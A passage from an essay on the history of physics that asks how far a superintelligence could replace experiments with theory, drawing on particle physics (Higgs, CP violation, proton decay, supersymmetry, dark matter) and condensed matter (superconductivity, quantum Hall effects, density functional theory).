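W mass ≈ 37.3 GeV ÷ sin θ, and Z mass = W mass ÷ cos θ

Experiments in the 1970s put sin²θ at about 0.23, which gives predicted masses of roughly 78 and 89 GeV for the two particles. In 1983 physicists at CERN found them at about 80 and 91 GeV. In *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980–2000*, a memoir by a theorist who took part, Dimopoulos (2026) recalls that several experiments seemed to contradict the theory until a 1978 measurement at the SLAC laboratory agreed with it strikingly well. Until then, theorists had skilfully built other models to fit results that were partly wrong.

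### The Higgs boson and its mass

The Yang–Mills equations in their simplest form describe particles without mass, but the weak force has such a short range that its carriers must be heavy. In 1964 Robert Brout, François Englert, Peter Higgs and others showed how a field that fills empty space could give them mass. Higgs pointed out that such a field should also have a particle of its own. The mass of this particle is

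m = v√(2λ)

where v is the strength of the field in empty space and λ measures how strongly the field acts on itself. Physicists knew v, about 246 GeV, from the rate of weak decays. But λ is a free parameter, and nothing anyone had measured at the time gave its value. In 1976 John Ellis, Mary Gaillard and Dimitri Nanopoulos wrote a guide to finding the particle in which they apologised to experimenters for having no idea of its mass.

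Theory could still narrow the search. In 1977 Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Hank Thacker calculated what happens when W bosons collide at high energy. If the Higgs boson were heavier than about 1,000 GeV, the standard calculation would give probabilities above 100%, so other new physics would have to appear by about that energy. A collider that could explore energies up to about 1,000 GeV was therefore almost certain to find either the Higgs or other new physics, which was a strong argument for building the LHC.

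Later measurements narrowed the range of possible Higgs masses from both ends. Searches at LEP, the collider that preceded the LHC, found no Higgs boson lighter than 114 GeV. Theorists used the masses of the W boson and the top quark to estimate a Higgs mass of about 94 GeV, with an upper limit of about 152 GeV. Experiments at the LHC found the particle in 2012 at 125 GeV, which makes the Higgs self-coupling λ about 0.13.

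In 2009 Mikhail Shaposhnikov and Christof Wetterich predicted a Higgs boson mass of 126 GeV, give or take a few GeV, which was remarkably close to the value measured later. They assumed that gravity behaves in a particular way at very high energies and that no new particles appear below those energies. Theorists had also published dozens of predictions based on other assumptions, spread over a wide range, so at least one was likely to be close. The match is some evidence for Shaposhnikov and Wetterich's assumptions, but nobody could have known in 2009 which prediction to trust.

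Even the Higgs boson's existence was less certain than it now seems. Dimopoulos worked on technicolor, a theory from the late 1970s that replaced the Higgs field with new particles bound together by a strong force. The theory was consistent, but the versions that also gave quarks mass tended to predict changes from one kind of quark to another that experimenters did not see.

### CP violation and the third family

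Physicists long assumed that the laws of nature are the same in a mirror. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang noticed that nobody had tested this for the weak force, and within months Chien-Shiung Wu showed that the assumption fails there. Most physicists then adopted a weaker assumption, called CP symmetry, that the laws stay the same if a mirror reflection is combined with swapping every particle for its antiparticle.

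In 1964 James Christenson, James Cronin, Val Fitch and René Turlay tested whether CP symmetry is exact, using neutral kaons, which are strange particles, at Brookhaven. Neutral kaons have a short-lived and a long-lived form. If CP symmetry is exact, the long-lived form cannot decay into two pions (a pion is a lighter particle made of a quark and an antiquark). The team let a beam travel far enough for the short-lived kaons to decay. They expected to set a stricter limit on two-pion decays of the long-lived form, but found about 45 among some 23,000 decays, or about one in 500.

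Lincoln Wolfenstein soon proposed a new, extremely weak force to explain the result. In 1973, Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa found a different explanation by counting the numbers needed to describe how the weak force turns one type of quark into another. With n families of quarks, an n × n table of complex numbers describes how readily each change happens. Because probabilities must add up to 100%, only n² real numbers in the table are independent. Physicists can remove 2n − 1 of these by redefining the quarks' waves, so those have no physical meaning. Of the rest, n(n − 1)/2 are ordinary angles and (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 are complex phases. The table allows CP violation only if it contains at least one phase.

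| Families of quarks | Independent numbers | Removable | Angles | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The minimum is therefore three families. In 1973 experimenters had evidence for only three quarks, less than two full families, so the argument was a bold use of mathematics. Experimenters found the fourth quark in 1974, the fifth in 1977 and the sixth in 1995.

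Kobayashi and Maskawa also listed other possible explanations, including extra fields like the Higgs field. Physicists needed experiments to choose among the competing explanations. Measurements of kaons at CERN and Fermilab had ruled out Wolfenstein's force by 1999, and in 2001 experiments in Japan and California found CP violation in particles containing the fifth quark, at about the level the three-family theory predicted.

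This episode supports both sides of the argument. Once the kaon result existed, two theorists predicted a whole family of quarks from it with a page of algebra, but without it they would have had little reason to look. Andrei Sakharov argued in 1967 that the universe could have come to contain more matter than antimatter only if CP symmetry fails, so a very good reasoner in 1963 might have taken the existence of matter as a hint that it does. But the first strong evidence for a hot Big Bang came in 1965, and before then a physicist could suppose that the universe had always contained more matter. The imbalance is also a poor guide to the details, because the CP violation in the three-family theory is much too small to explain it.

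### Were the theorists just not good enough?

Someone who expects a superintelligence to need few experiments can answer that surprises like this show only the limits of human theorists. That may be right for the tau, a heavier relative of the electron and the muon. Anyone who took Kobayashi and Maskawa's idea of a third family seriously in 1973 could have inferred that the family also needed a particle with charge −1 to make its charges add up to zero. Martin Perl and his colleagues announced evidence for the tau in 1975, after looking for heavy relatives of the electron that no established theory required.

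The objection fails for the muon, which Carl Anderson and Seth Neddermeyer found in cosmic rays in 1936. Isidor Rabi famously asked, "Who ordered that?" Atoms work without muons. The muon changes the strength of the electron's magnetism by only about three parts in a trillion, and in 1936 nobody could measure that magnetism to even one part in a thousand. Apart from the cosmic-ray tracks that revealed the muon, physicists had no data that depended noticeably on whether it existed.

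A reasoner could still have guessed that nature contains heavier copies of the electron, since that hypothesis is short. But it would also have had to guess their number and masses, neither of which physicists can yet explain. A theory can also make it harder to recognise what an experiment has found. In 1935 Hideki Yukawa predicted a particle of about the muon's mass that carries the force between protons and neutrons. Many physicists took the muon for Yukawa's particle until 1947, when experiments showed that it hardly interacts with nuclei. That year physicists discovered the pion, which did fit his prediction. George Rochester and Clifford Butler also found the first strange particles that year, from V-shaped tracks in their cloud chamber, and physicists had no more reason to expect these than the muon.

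The accelerating expansion of the universe is harder to classify. In 1987 Weinberg used the many-universes explanation of a small cosmological constant to derive an upper limit on its value. Dimopoulos heard the argument from him that October and thought "the great man had lost his marbles". In 1998 two teams found from distant supernovae that the expansion is speeding up. The cosmological constant they inferred was well below Weinberg's upper limit, but within a range that he and two colleagues had recently calculated to be reasonably likely. Some cosmologists had also argued in the mid-1990s that a cosmological constant would explain why the universe seemed to contain too little matter and to be younger than its oldest stars. So the earlier data pointed towards acceleration, but most physicists had good reason to wait for the supernova measurements.

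### Proton decay

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed SU(5), the simplest theory that unites the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces. It treats quarks and electrons as different states of the same thing, so a quark can turn into a positron and a proton can decay. The decay is rare because the particles that cause it are extremely heavy. The proton's average lifetime is proportional to the fourth power of their mass.

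The simplest version predicted a proton lifetime of about 10³¹ years for decay into a positron and a neutral pion, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, according to *Search for Proton Decay via p → νK+* (2014). Experimenters can test such a long lifetime by watching many protons at once. Super-Kamiokande, a 50,000-tonne tank of water under a mountain in Japan, has collected pure-water data equivalent to watching about 1.3 × 10³⁵ protons for a year. If the lifetime were 10³¹ years, about 13,000 of those protons should have decayed, and the detector would have picked out about 5,000 of them at the 38% efficiency that *Understanding the impact of nuclear effects on proton decay searches* (2026) gives for this decay.

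Super-Kamiokande has found no clear case of proton decay. Its 2020 lower limit on the proton's lifetime for decay into a positron and a pion is 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, more than 2,000 times the central prediction. Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0*, looked for decays with two pions and found one candidate of each type, about as many as atmospheric neutrinos would produce. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) reports no sign of decays in which an invisible particle escapes.

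Supersymmetry offered a possible solution. In 1981, Dimopoulos and his colleagues calculated that it makes M about 30 times larger, which lengthens the proton's lifetime by a factor of 30⁴, or nearly a million. He presented this at a conference in Michigan where another team reported three events that looked like proton decay, and he briefly worried about his career. The events were never confirmed, but Weinberg and others soon noticed that his calculation had missed another way for protons to decay in supersymmetric theories. The simplest supersymmetric version then predicted decays into a kaon and a neutrino that experiments have also ruled out.

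A better mathematician would have caught that oversight. By contrast, the calculation behind the original SU(5) prediction was correct, but it assumed that no unknown particles exist between the energies of the weak force and M, a range of about twelve powers of ten that nobody had explored. More complicated unified theories allow longer lifetimes, so protons may still decay. Hyper-Kamiokande, the next Japanese detector, should be sensitive to lifetimes of about 10³⁵ years after ten years of running.

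### Why theorists expected superpartners

The case for finding superpartners at the LHC depended on a principle called naturalness. Quantum corrections from heavy particles affect the Higgs boson's mass. In simplified form,

(measured mass)² = (starting value)² + (a number) × M²

where M is now the mass of the heaviest particles that affect the Higgs boson. If M is near the Planck energy of 10¹⁹ GeV, M² is about 10³⁸, while the square of the Higgs mass is only about 10⁴. The terms on the right then have to cancel to about one part in 10³⁴. Nothing in mathematics forbids this, but most theorists thought that such a cancellation needed an explanation.

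Supersymmetry explains the Higgs boson's small mass, because each particle's correction to it has the opposite sign to its superpartner's. If the partners had equal masses, the corrections would cancel. Experimenters would already have seen partners that light, so they must be heavier. The remainder then grows with the square of the superpartners' mass. Leaving out numerical factors, superpartners at 1,000 GeV would require a further cancellation of about one part in 64, and superpartners at 10,000 GeV one part in 6,400. The formula sets no limit on how much cancellation is acceptable. *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* (2025) suggests that theorists were in effect asking at what superpartner mass they would "begin to squirm", and that their answer was about 1,000 GeV.

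They had reasons to trust this instinct. In 1974 Gaillard and Lee used similar reasoning about kaons to estimate the mass of the undiscovered fourth quark at about 1.5 GeV, and experimenters found it there within months. In 1991 precise data from LEP and SLAC let theorists calculate how the strengths of the three forces change with energy. The strengths narrowly fail to meet in the Standard Model, but with superpartners they meet at about 2 × 10¹⁶ GeV, to within a few percent. Dimopoulos writes that he and many others took this as a sign that they were already seeing indirect effects of superpartners.

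But LEP found no superpartners, and neither has the LHC. LHC experiments have ruled out gluinos, the partners of gluons, up to about 2,250 GeV in standard versions of the theory, according to *Prospects for supersymmetry at high luminosity LHC* (2025). *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025), a review from CMS, one of the LHC's two largest experiments, finds that the surviving models have heavier superpartners than before. Greco (2026), writing for ATLAS, the other large experiment, says in *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* that the rising limits have made less simple versions of supersymmetry more interesting.

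Supporters can still call the theory natural. *Prospects for supersymmetry at high luminosity LHC* prefers a more lenient measure of cancellation, under which the top quark's partner could weigh up to 3,000 GeV, well beyond the current limits. That measure may be better, but if physicists can choose it after seeing the data, naturalness makes no firm prediction about what a given collider will find.

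Dimopoulos now favours a version of supersymmetry that doesn't require the Higgs mass to be natural, and thinks the colliders best able to test it may be half a century away. But Peskin (2025) argues in *What is the Hierarchy Problem?* that the original question remains, because physicists still don't know what explains the Higgs boson.

The failed expectation is a warning for anyone who hopes to replace experiments with mathematics. Theorists correctly calculated how superpartners would affect the Higgs mass and how a collider would produce them, but they could not calculate whether large cancellations occur in nature. A perfect mathematician in 1981 would have reached the same conditional conclusion, that superpartners should be near 1,000 GeV if naturalness holds. A more careful reasoner might have thought naturalness less likely, since the cosmological constant already seemed to require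 a far worse cancellation, but would still have needed the LHC to find out.

### Dark matter

Supersymmetry also seemed to explain dark matter. In many versions, the lightest superpartner is stable and invisible, a weakly interacting massive particle, or WIMP. In the hot early universe, WIMPs would have constantly formed and then destroyed one another when they met. As the universe expanded, they would have become too spread out to meet, and those left would still exist today. The more readily they destroyed one another, the fewer would remain. A particle with roughly the mass and interaction strength of the weak force's carriers would leave about the amount of dark matter that astronomers infer.

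This agreement impressed physicists, but it shows only that WIMPs could be the dark matter. Many other particles could produce the same amount of dark matter in other ways. *Hunting dark matter*, a review of the searches by Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues (2026), also mentions black holes from the early universe and changes to the law of gravity as possibilities.

Experimenters look for WIMPs by waiting for one to strike an atom deep underground. They express the chance of a collision as a cross section, the effective size of the target. A WIMP that interacts through the Z boson in the most straightforward way would have a cross section of about 10⁻³⁹ cm² for each proton or neutron. The LZ experiment, a ten-tonne tank of liquid xenon in South Dakota, has ruled out cross sections above 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ cm² for a particle of 40 GeV. That limit is several hundred million times smaller than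 the cross section of the simplest candidates, so they are excluded, but some WIMPs would interact even more weakly than the limit.

On September 1, 2026, the LZ team reported a single event that it could not easily explain. A xenon nucleus recoiled with about 248 keV of energy, where the team expected almost no background. Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) puts the significance at 2.6 standard deviations, which means ordinary background would produce something this unusual about 0.5% of the time. The team did not claim a discovery. The event was in data from 2023 and 2024 that the team had already searched for simpler kinds of WIMP, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right that old data can contain more than people have noticed.

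Theorists responded quickly. The reference lists of *Inferring dark matter masses and interactions from high recoil energy events* (2026) and *The Electron-Recoil Response Tail and the LZ High-Energy Event Background* (2026) together include more than 20 papers on the event from September alone. The proposed explanations include superpartners of the Higgs boson, fast-moving dark particles, and disappearing neutrons. Many of the papers propose dark matter that must absorb energy before it can scatter, which would explain the lack of weaker recoils. *Model-Independent Sideband Constraints on Inelastic Dark Matter at the LZ High-Recoil Candidate* (2026) calculates that a search for recoils between 271 and 800 keV would decisively test some of those models. An AI could have written all of these papers in an afternoon and worked out the same test, but it would need data that showed more recoils,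 or convincingly showed none, to know whether any of the papers is right.

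## Condensed matter: known laws, unforeseen behaviour

Particle physicists often lack the data to tell which laws are right, but condensed matter physicists, who study solids and liquids, rarely have that problem. They have known the equation that governs ordinary matter since Erwin Schrödinger published it in 1926. It needs only a few measured numbers: Planck's constant and the masses and charges of electrons and atomic nuclei (Laughlin and Pines, *The Theory of Everything*, 2000). Dirac wrote in 1929 that physicists knew the laws behind all of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was solving the equations.

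Experimenters found superconductivity, the quantum Hall effects and many other condensed matter phenomena before any theorist had predicted them, even though mathematics should be able to replace experiments in this field if it can anywhere.

### Why nobody can simply solve the equation

Measuring an electron's spin gives one of two results, up or down. Three spins therefore have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible arrangements, and a quantum state assigns a number to each. A grain of sand has far more than 300 electrons, but even 300 spins require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no ordinary computer could store such a list.

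Laughlin and Pines call this a "catastrophe of dimension". They write that nobody can solve the equation accurately for more than about ten particles, and that no future computer will change this. That was too pessimistic, as specialists have since solved some model magnets with about 50 spins exactly. The states that occur in nature can also often be described with far fewer than 10⁹⁰ numbers. For example, one sentence describes the state in which all 300 spins point up. In 1992 Steven White found a method that keeps only the important part of a state. It gives very accurate results for chains of hundreds of spins but works less well in two or three dimensions.

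The exponential growth therefore rules out brute force, but a good enough mathematician might still guess the short description.

### Anderson and the reductionists

Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) gives the best-known account of why the basic equation explains so little by itself. Anderson accepts that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denies that anyone could therefore "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". Large collections of particles show emergent behaviour, meaning collective behaviour that is hard to foresee from the laws for each particle.

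His first example is ammonia, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogens. The laws are the same on both sides of the triangle, so a state that never changes must be an equal mixture of the pyramid and its upside-down version. The nitrogen atom passes through the triangle and back about 30 billion times a second. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never inverts like this and stays either left-handed or right-handed, although the laws are the same for both forms.

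A crystal's atoms sit in particular places, although the laws of physics are the same everywhere. Physicists call this broken symmetry, and it becomes more important as systems grow. Anderson thinks a theorist starting from the equation alone would have great trouble deriving such states, because the equation doesn't indicate which unsymmetrical arrangement to consider.

Laughlin and Pines go further, pointing out that some measurements on large, impure samples give exact combinations of fundamental constants. For example, the magnetic flux through a superconducting ring comes in steps of hc/2e, where h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light and e the electron's charge. They argue that "exact results cannot be predicted by approximate calculations", and conclude that these effects cannot be deduced from the equation. In their view, a theorist could not work out the rules of emergent behaviour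 from the equation without experiments.

Steven Weinberg defended reductionism against Anderson in 1987, when the two testified on opposite sides about whether the United States should build a $4.4 billion collider. In *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony*, Weinberg (1987) says physicists have a method that could calculate anything in chemistry, given a big enough computer and enough patience. But he concedes that a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce only a mountain of tape, in which nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature. In a 1995 essay for The New York Review of Books, he separated reductionism as a view of nature from reductionism as a way of doing research. He argued that a forecaster may do better by thinking about cold fronts than molecules, but that cold fronts have no laws independent of physics.

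Anderson and Weinberg disagreed less than their slogans suggest. *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) points out that Anderson, too, was a reductionist about nature and doubted only that people could carry out the deduction in practice. Anderson (2002), reviewing Weinberg's essays in *Facing Up*, wrote that he agreed with 99% of Weinberg's opinions. Weinberg's mountain of tape might also be less of an obstacle for an AI, which could search it for patterns.

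In *Less is Different*, the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield (2011) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. He argues that theorists can deduce new behaviour if they let the number of particles grow to infinity. Strictly speaking, a sharp boiling point exists only in that limit, but a kettle of water has enough particles to approximate one closely. Taking such a limit is ordinary mathematics, so a behaviour can be emergent and still follow from the equation.

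### Superconductivity

In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury with liquid helium and found that its electrical resistance vanished at about 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Nobody could have explained this for the first 15 years, because quantum mechanics did not yet exist. By Anderson's count, physicists then had every law they needed but took another 30 years to find the explanation. Bohr, Heisenberg and Feynman were among those who tried and failed.

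The most useful clue came in 1950, when two American teams compared samples of mercury with different mixtures of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. As the average mass rose from 199.5 to 203.4 atomic units, the transition temperature fell from 4.185 to 4.146 kelvin. This fits a temperature proportional to 1/√M, where M is the atomic mass. The frequency of atomic vibrations depends on mass in the same way, so the vibrations had to be involved.

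The vibrations let electrons attract one another. A passing electron pulls the positively charged atoms of the metal slightly towards it. The atoms are heavy and slow to return, so for a moment they leave a positive region that attracts a second electron. In 1956 Leon Cooper showed that even a very weak attraction can bind two electrons in a metal into a pair. The next year he, John Bardeen and Robert Schrieffer published the full explanation, known as BCS theory. The transition temperature T is roughly

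kT = 1.13 ħω × e^(−1/λ)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, ω is a typical vibration frequency and λ is the strength of the attraction.

The formula helps to explain why the problem took so long to solve. Theorists usually start with electrons that do not interact, then add corrections proportional to λ, λ² and so on. Here all these corrections are zero, because e^(−1/λ) shrinks faster than any power of λ, so even calculating a million terms would not have revealed superconductivity. Schrieffer instead guessed a short formula for the state of all the pairs at once, which made the list of 10⁹⁰ numbers unnecessary.

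A much better mathematician could probably have done this in the 1930s. Herbert Fröhlich proposed that vibrations were responsible before he had heard of the isotope measurements, though he could not turn the idea into a working theory. But all these theorists knew that superconductivity existed, and probably none of them would have looked for it if Kamerlingh Onnes had not already found it.

### The copper oxides

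In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 30 kelvin in an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper. The previous record was 23 kelvin. By 1987 other physicists had reached 93 kelvin with a related material, well above the temperature at which most theorists thought atomic vibrations could cause superconductivity. The parent compounds of these copper oxides, or cuprates, are magnetic insulators, so they had seemed unlikely superconductors.

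Forty years later, physicists still have no accepted theory of them. Bathinda (2026), in *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors*, describes three schools:

- Magnetic fluctuations bind the electrons, much as vibrations do in mercury.
- Repulsion is enough, because electrons can pair up in a pattern that keeps them apart.
- The binding comes from superexchange, a quantum effect that makes neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. Anderson favoured this view.

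A 2022 experiment supported superexchange. Shane O'Mahony and his colleagues studied a cuprate whose crystal structure ripples every 2.6 nanometres. They found more electron pairs where moving an electron from oxygen to copper took less energy, and the difference was about as large as theorists had calculated. Bathinda considers this an important step but thinks the hardest test remains. When physicists suppress superconductivity in a cuprate, part of its resistance rises in direct proportion to temperature. In cuprates with more than the ideal number of charge carriers, the size of that part is proportional to the superconducting transition temperature, and no one has yet derived this relationship from theory.

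Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, had language models read nearly 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductivity. They found that 5,446 supported at least one of nine mechanisms, and that these papers supported 1.79 mechanisms on average. Cheng and colleagues write that the disagreement over mechanisms is "not due to a scarcity of data". They point out that the most common measurements are indirect and fit several explanations, so the data are less useful as evidence than their volume suggests.

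Experimenters are still finding new facts for a theory to explain. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation's *Quantum Tug-of-War Limits Higher-Temperature Superconductivity* reported that a competing state of matter limits superconductivity in cuprates. *A layer-number perspective on high-temperature superconductivity in the BSCCO family* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the open question of why the transition temperature in one family of cuprates is highest in crystals with about three copper-oxide layers.

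Many theorists study the cuprates with the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the points of a grid and the energy rises whenever two share a point. The rules fit in a sentence, but theorists have argued for decades about what they predict. In 2020 a team of specialists calculated that the simplest version does not superconduct under the conditions most relevant to cuprates. In 2024 several of the same theorists found that the model does superconduct if electrons can also hop diagonally. The competing states differ in energy by only about a hundredth of the hopping energy, so a small error in the calculation can reverse the answer.

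Laughlin and Pines doubted that anyone could deduce the behaviour of cuprates from the basic equation, even in principle. The Hubbard results suggest that the main difficulty is making the calculations accurate enough, which better mathematics could help with. Hiroi (2026), in *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists*, expects the explanation of superconductivity in cuprates to turn out fairly simple, as it did for mercury.

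### The quantum Hall effects

If a current flows through a thin sheet in a magnetic field, a voltage appears across the sheet, at right angles to the current. The ratio of this voltage to the current is the Hall resistance. In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing measured it in a layer of electrons close to absolute zero, in a very strong field. As he changed the number of electrons, the resistance stayed on flat steps at

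h ÷ (ne²) ≈ 25,813 ohms ÷ n

where n is a whole number. Theorists in Japan had calculated such values in 1975, but they used an approximation and did not expect the result to be exact. The real steps are accurate to better than one part in a billion, even in samples with many impurities.

David Thouless and his colleagues found the reason in 1982. The number n counts how many times the electrons' quantum state twists, in a precise mathematical sense, and this count must be a whole number. Small changes to the material therefore don't change n at all.

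In 2009 Matthew Hastings and Spyridon Michalakis proved that the steps are exact for a broad class of models with interacting electrons. They had to assume an energy gap between the lowest state and the others, but they did not have to solve the microscopic equation. Laughlin and Pines had included this effect among those they said nobody could deduce from that equation. They were right that approximate calculations can't establish an exact number, but it can be established by a mathematical proof.

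In 1982 Daniel Tsui and Horst Störmer, who were looking for a crystal made of electrons, found a step at n = 1/3. The explanation for whole numbers works even if the electrons ignore one another, but a fraction requires them to interact. Without repulsion, an enormous number of arrangements have the same energy, so theorists had no obvious starting point to correct. In 1983 Laughlin guessed the answer:

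ψ = (product over all pairs of (zᵢ − zⱼ)³) × e^(−Σ|zᵢ|²/4ℓ²)

Here zᵢ gives the position of electron i as a complex number, and ℓ is a length set by the magnetic field. The factor (zᵢ − zⱼ)³ is zero when two electrons meet, which keeps them apart and lowers their energy. The power has to be odd because the electrons' state must change sign when any two of them swap places. A power of 1 gives a full layer with n = 1, and a power of 3 gives n = 1/3.

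The formula has no parameters to fit to data. For a handful of electrons, computers can solve the equation directly, and the solution's overlap with Laughlin's state is more than 99%. The formula also implies that disturbances in the layer carry a third of an electron's charge, which experimenters confirmed in 1997. Computers in 1980 could already have solved such small cases at many densities, and the results might have shown that one third was special. But nobody had a reason to run those calculations until Tsui and Störmer saw the step.

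### When theorists came first

Theorists have done much better when building on an idea that experiments had already led them to. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a 22-year-old student at Cambridge who had attended Anderson's lectures, used BCS theory to study two superconductors with a thin insulator between them. He predicted that electron pairs would cross the insulator without any voltage. With a voltage V, the current would oscillate at 2eV/h, or about 484 billion times a second for each thousandth of a volt. Bardeen publicly doubted this, but Anderson and John Rowell observed the current in 1963. Other experimenters had probably seen it earlier and mistaken it for a short circuit. Anderson writes that Josephson would probably have missed the effect if theorists had not already understood the broken symmetry in superconductors.

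The quantum Hall effect led to topological insulators in a similar way. These materials insulate on the inside but conduct along their edges or surfaces. The same kind of twist protects this conduction, but without a magnetic field. In 2006 Andrei Bernevig, Taylor Hughes and Shoucheng Zhang calculated that a layer of mercury telluride (HgTe) would be a topological insulator if it was thicker than about 6.3 nanometres. Its two edges should then have a combined conductance of 2e²/h. In 2007 Laurens Molenkamp's group in Würzburg made HgTe layers and measured about that conductance in the thicker ones but not in the thin ones.

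High-pressure hydrides are the clearest success for calculation from the basic equation. Hydrogen atoms are light and vibrate quickly, and BCS theory implies that fast vibrations help superconductivity. Neil Ashcroft suggested in 1968 that metallic hydrogen might superconduct at high temperatures, and in 2004 that compounds rich in hydrogen might do so at lower pressures. Computers later searched for stable crystal structures and calculated their transition temperatures before anyone had measured them:

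| Compound | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur hydride (H₃S) | 191–204 K (2014) | 203 K (2015) |
| Lanthanum hydride (LaH₁₀) | 274–286 K (2017) | about 250 K (2019) |
| Calcium hydride (CaH₆) | 220–235 K (2012) | 215 K (2022) |

All three need more than a million times atmospheric pressure, so they have no practical use yet. The agreement is impressive because the BCS formula magnifies errors in λ. If λ is 0.25, raising it by 10% raises the transition temperature by 44%. Theorists had two advantages with hydrides that they lack with cuprates. In hydrides λ is much larger, which makes the temperature less sensitive to such errors, and theorists already knew the mechanism.

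### How accurately can anyone calculate a material?

The hydride calculations relied on density functional theory, or DFT. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density of electrons at each point determines the lowest energy of a material. The density depends on only three coordinates, while the full quantum state depends on three for every electron. Their proof guarantees that an exact formula for the energy exists, but one part of it is unknown, so physicists have to approximate that part. According to titotal's *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, DFT can simulate hundreds of atoms in seconds with reasonable results.

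titotal has used the band gap to argue that a superintelligence would still need experiments. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, and it determines, for instance, the colour of an LED. A simple version of DFT, called LDA, often gets it wrong by a factor of two or more. A more elaborate method called GW does much better, but in the 2006 results that titotal cites, it still missed by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. It also costs more. titotal estimates these times for a 128-core computer:

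| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

titotal concludes that nobody can guarantee an accuracy of 1% for an arbitrary material, and that a plan to design molecular machines by thought alone would therefore need trial runs.

Physicists have already eased some of these limits. In 2020 a team used the entire Summit supercomputer to run GW calculations with more than 10,000 electrons in minutes. Much of the error for diamond came from a known effect, which physicists can now calculate. The atoms vibrate even at absolute zero, and this narrows the band gap by about 6%. Newer versions of GW also account for the attraction between an electron and the hole it leaves behind.

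DFT itself has also improved. In 2025 Microsoft released Skala, a neural network that approximates the unknown part of the energy formula. It calculates the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms about as accurately as chemists usually want. Its developers trained it on more than 100,000 energies from slower, more accurate calculations, so they improved the method without new measurements. This accuracy for small molecules doesn't solve the band-gap problem for solids.

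titotal's test is also stricter than an inventor needs. An AI that wants a device to work doesn't have to predict every material to 1%. It can choose materials that are easy to calculate and designs that tolerate errors, much as theorists chose hydrides because they already understood the mechanism. This makes design by calculation more plausible than the band-gap figures suggest, at least for devices that such materials can provide.

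### What more mathematical skill could cure

Some discoveries came late only because nobody had done the right calculation. Chemists had made magnesium diboride since the 1950s, but nobody noticed until 2001 that it superconducts at 39 kelvin. It is a BCS superconductor, and theorists explained it within months. Manufacturers had used bismuth telluride in cooling devices for decades before physicists recognised it as a topological insulator. In 2019, researchers who checked about 27,000 known materials by computer found that more than a quarter had topological electronic states. An AI that understood BCS theory and electronic topology could have found such materials from a list of known crystals, and it might have thought of those theories sooner.

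Whether mathematics can predict the behaviour of every material is less certain. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no method can decide, for every possible grid of interacting spins, whether there is an energy gap above the lowest state. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that an efficient way to calculate the exact DFT formula would also solve problems that computer scientists think are too hard even for quantum computers. Both results depend on artificial worst cases. If a real material settles into its lowest state within seconds in a laboratory, a large enough quantum computer should be able to simulate the process. Physicists already do something similar when they build the Hubbard model out of cold atoms and lasers and measure what the atoms do instead of calculating it.

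Better mathematics also can't supply missing facts about a particular object. titotal gives the example of a block of silicon. Even someone who could solve Schrödinger's equation exactly could not calculate the block's band gap without measurements of its temperature, pressure and impurities.

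## Where physics has waited for theory

In condensed matter, physicists have mostly waited for theory, while in quantum gravity they are mostly waiting for experimental data. Several of the longest waits in the history of physics were for both, one after the other.

Physics faces a theory bottleneck when the decisive data exist but the explanation or calculation does not. It faces a data bottleneck when theorists have a prediction, or several theories to choose from, but nobody has the measurement that would decide. To tell which bottleneck physicists faced at a given time, we can ask whether a perfect mathematician or the result of any experiment they chose would have ended their wait.

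### How long the waits were

| What came first | What ended the wait | Wait | What arrived in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observation first** | | | |
| Mercury's extra turning, 1859 | General relativity, 1915 | 56 years | Special relativity (1905) |
| Balmer's formula for hydrogen's colours, 1885 | Bohr's atom, 1913 | 28 years | Electron (1897), Planck's constant (1900), nucleus (1911) |
| Superconductivity, 1911 | BCS theory, 1957 | 46 years | Quantum mechanics (1925–26) |
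| Electron's magnetism 0.1% too strong, 1947 | Schwinger's calculation, 1947 | Months | Nothing |
| Superconducting copper oxides, 1986 | No accepted theory yet | 40 years so far | Thousands of further experiments |
| **Prediction first** | | | |
| Electromagnetic waves, 1865 | Hertz's experiments, 1888 | 23 years | Circuits that oscillate fast enough |
| Gravitational waves, 1916 | LIGO, 2015 | 99 years | Lasers (1960) |
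| Bose–Einstein condensation, 1925 | Cold rubidium gas, 1995 | 70 years | Lasers, laser cooling (1980s) |
| Neutrino, 1930 | Reactor experiment, 1956 | 26 years | Nuclear reactors (1942) |
| Higgs boson, 1964 | LHC, 2012 | 48 years | The LHC (2008) |
| Doubts about mirror symmetry, 1956 | Experiments with nuclei and muons, 1957 | Months | Nothing |

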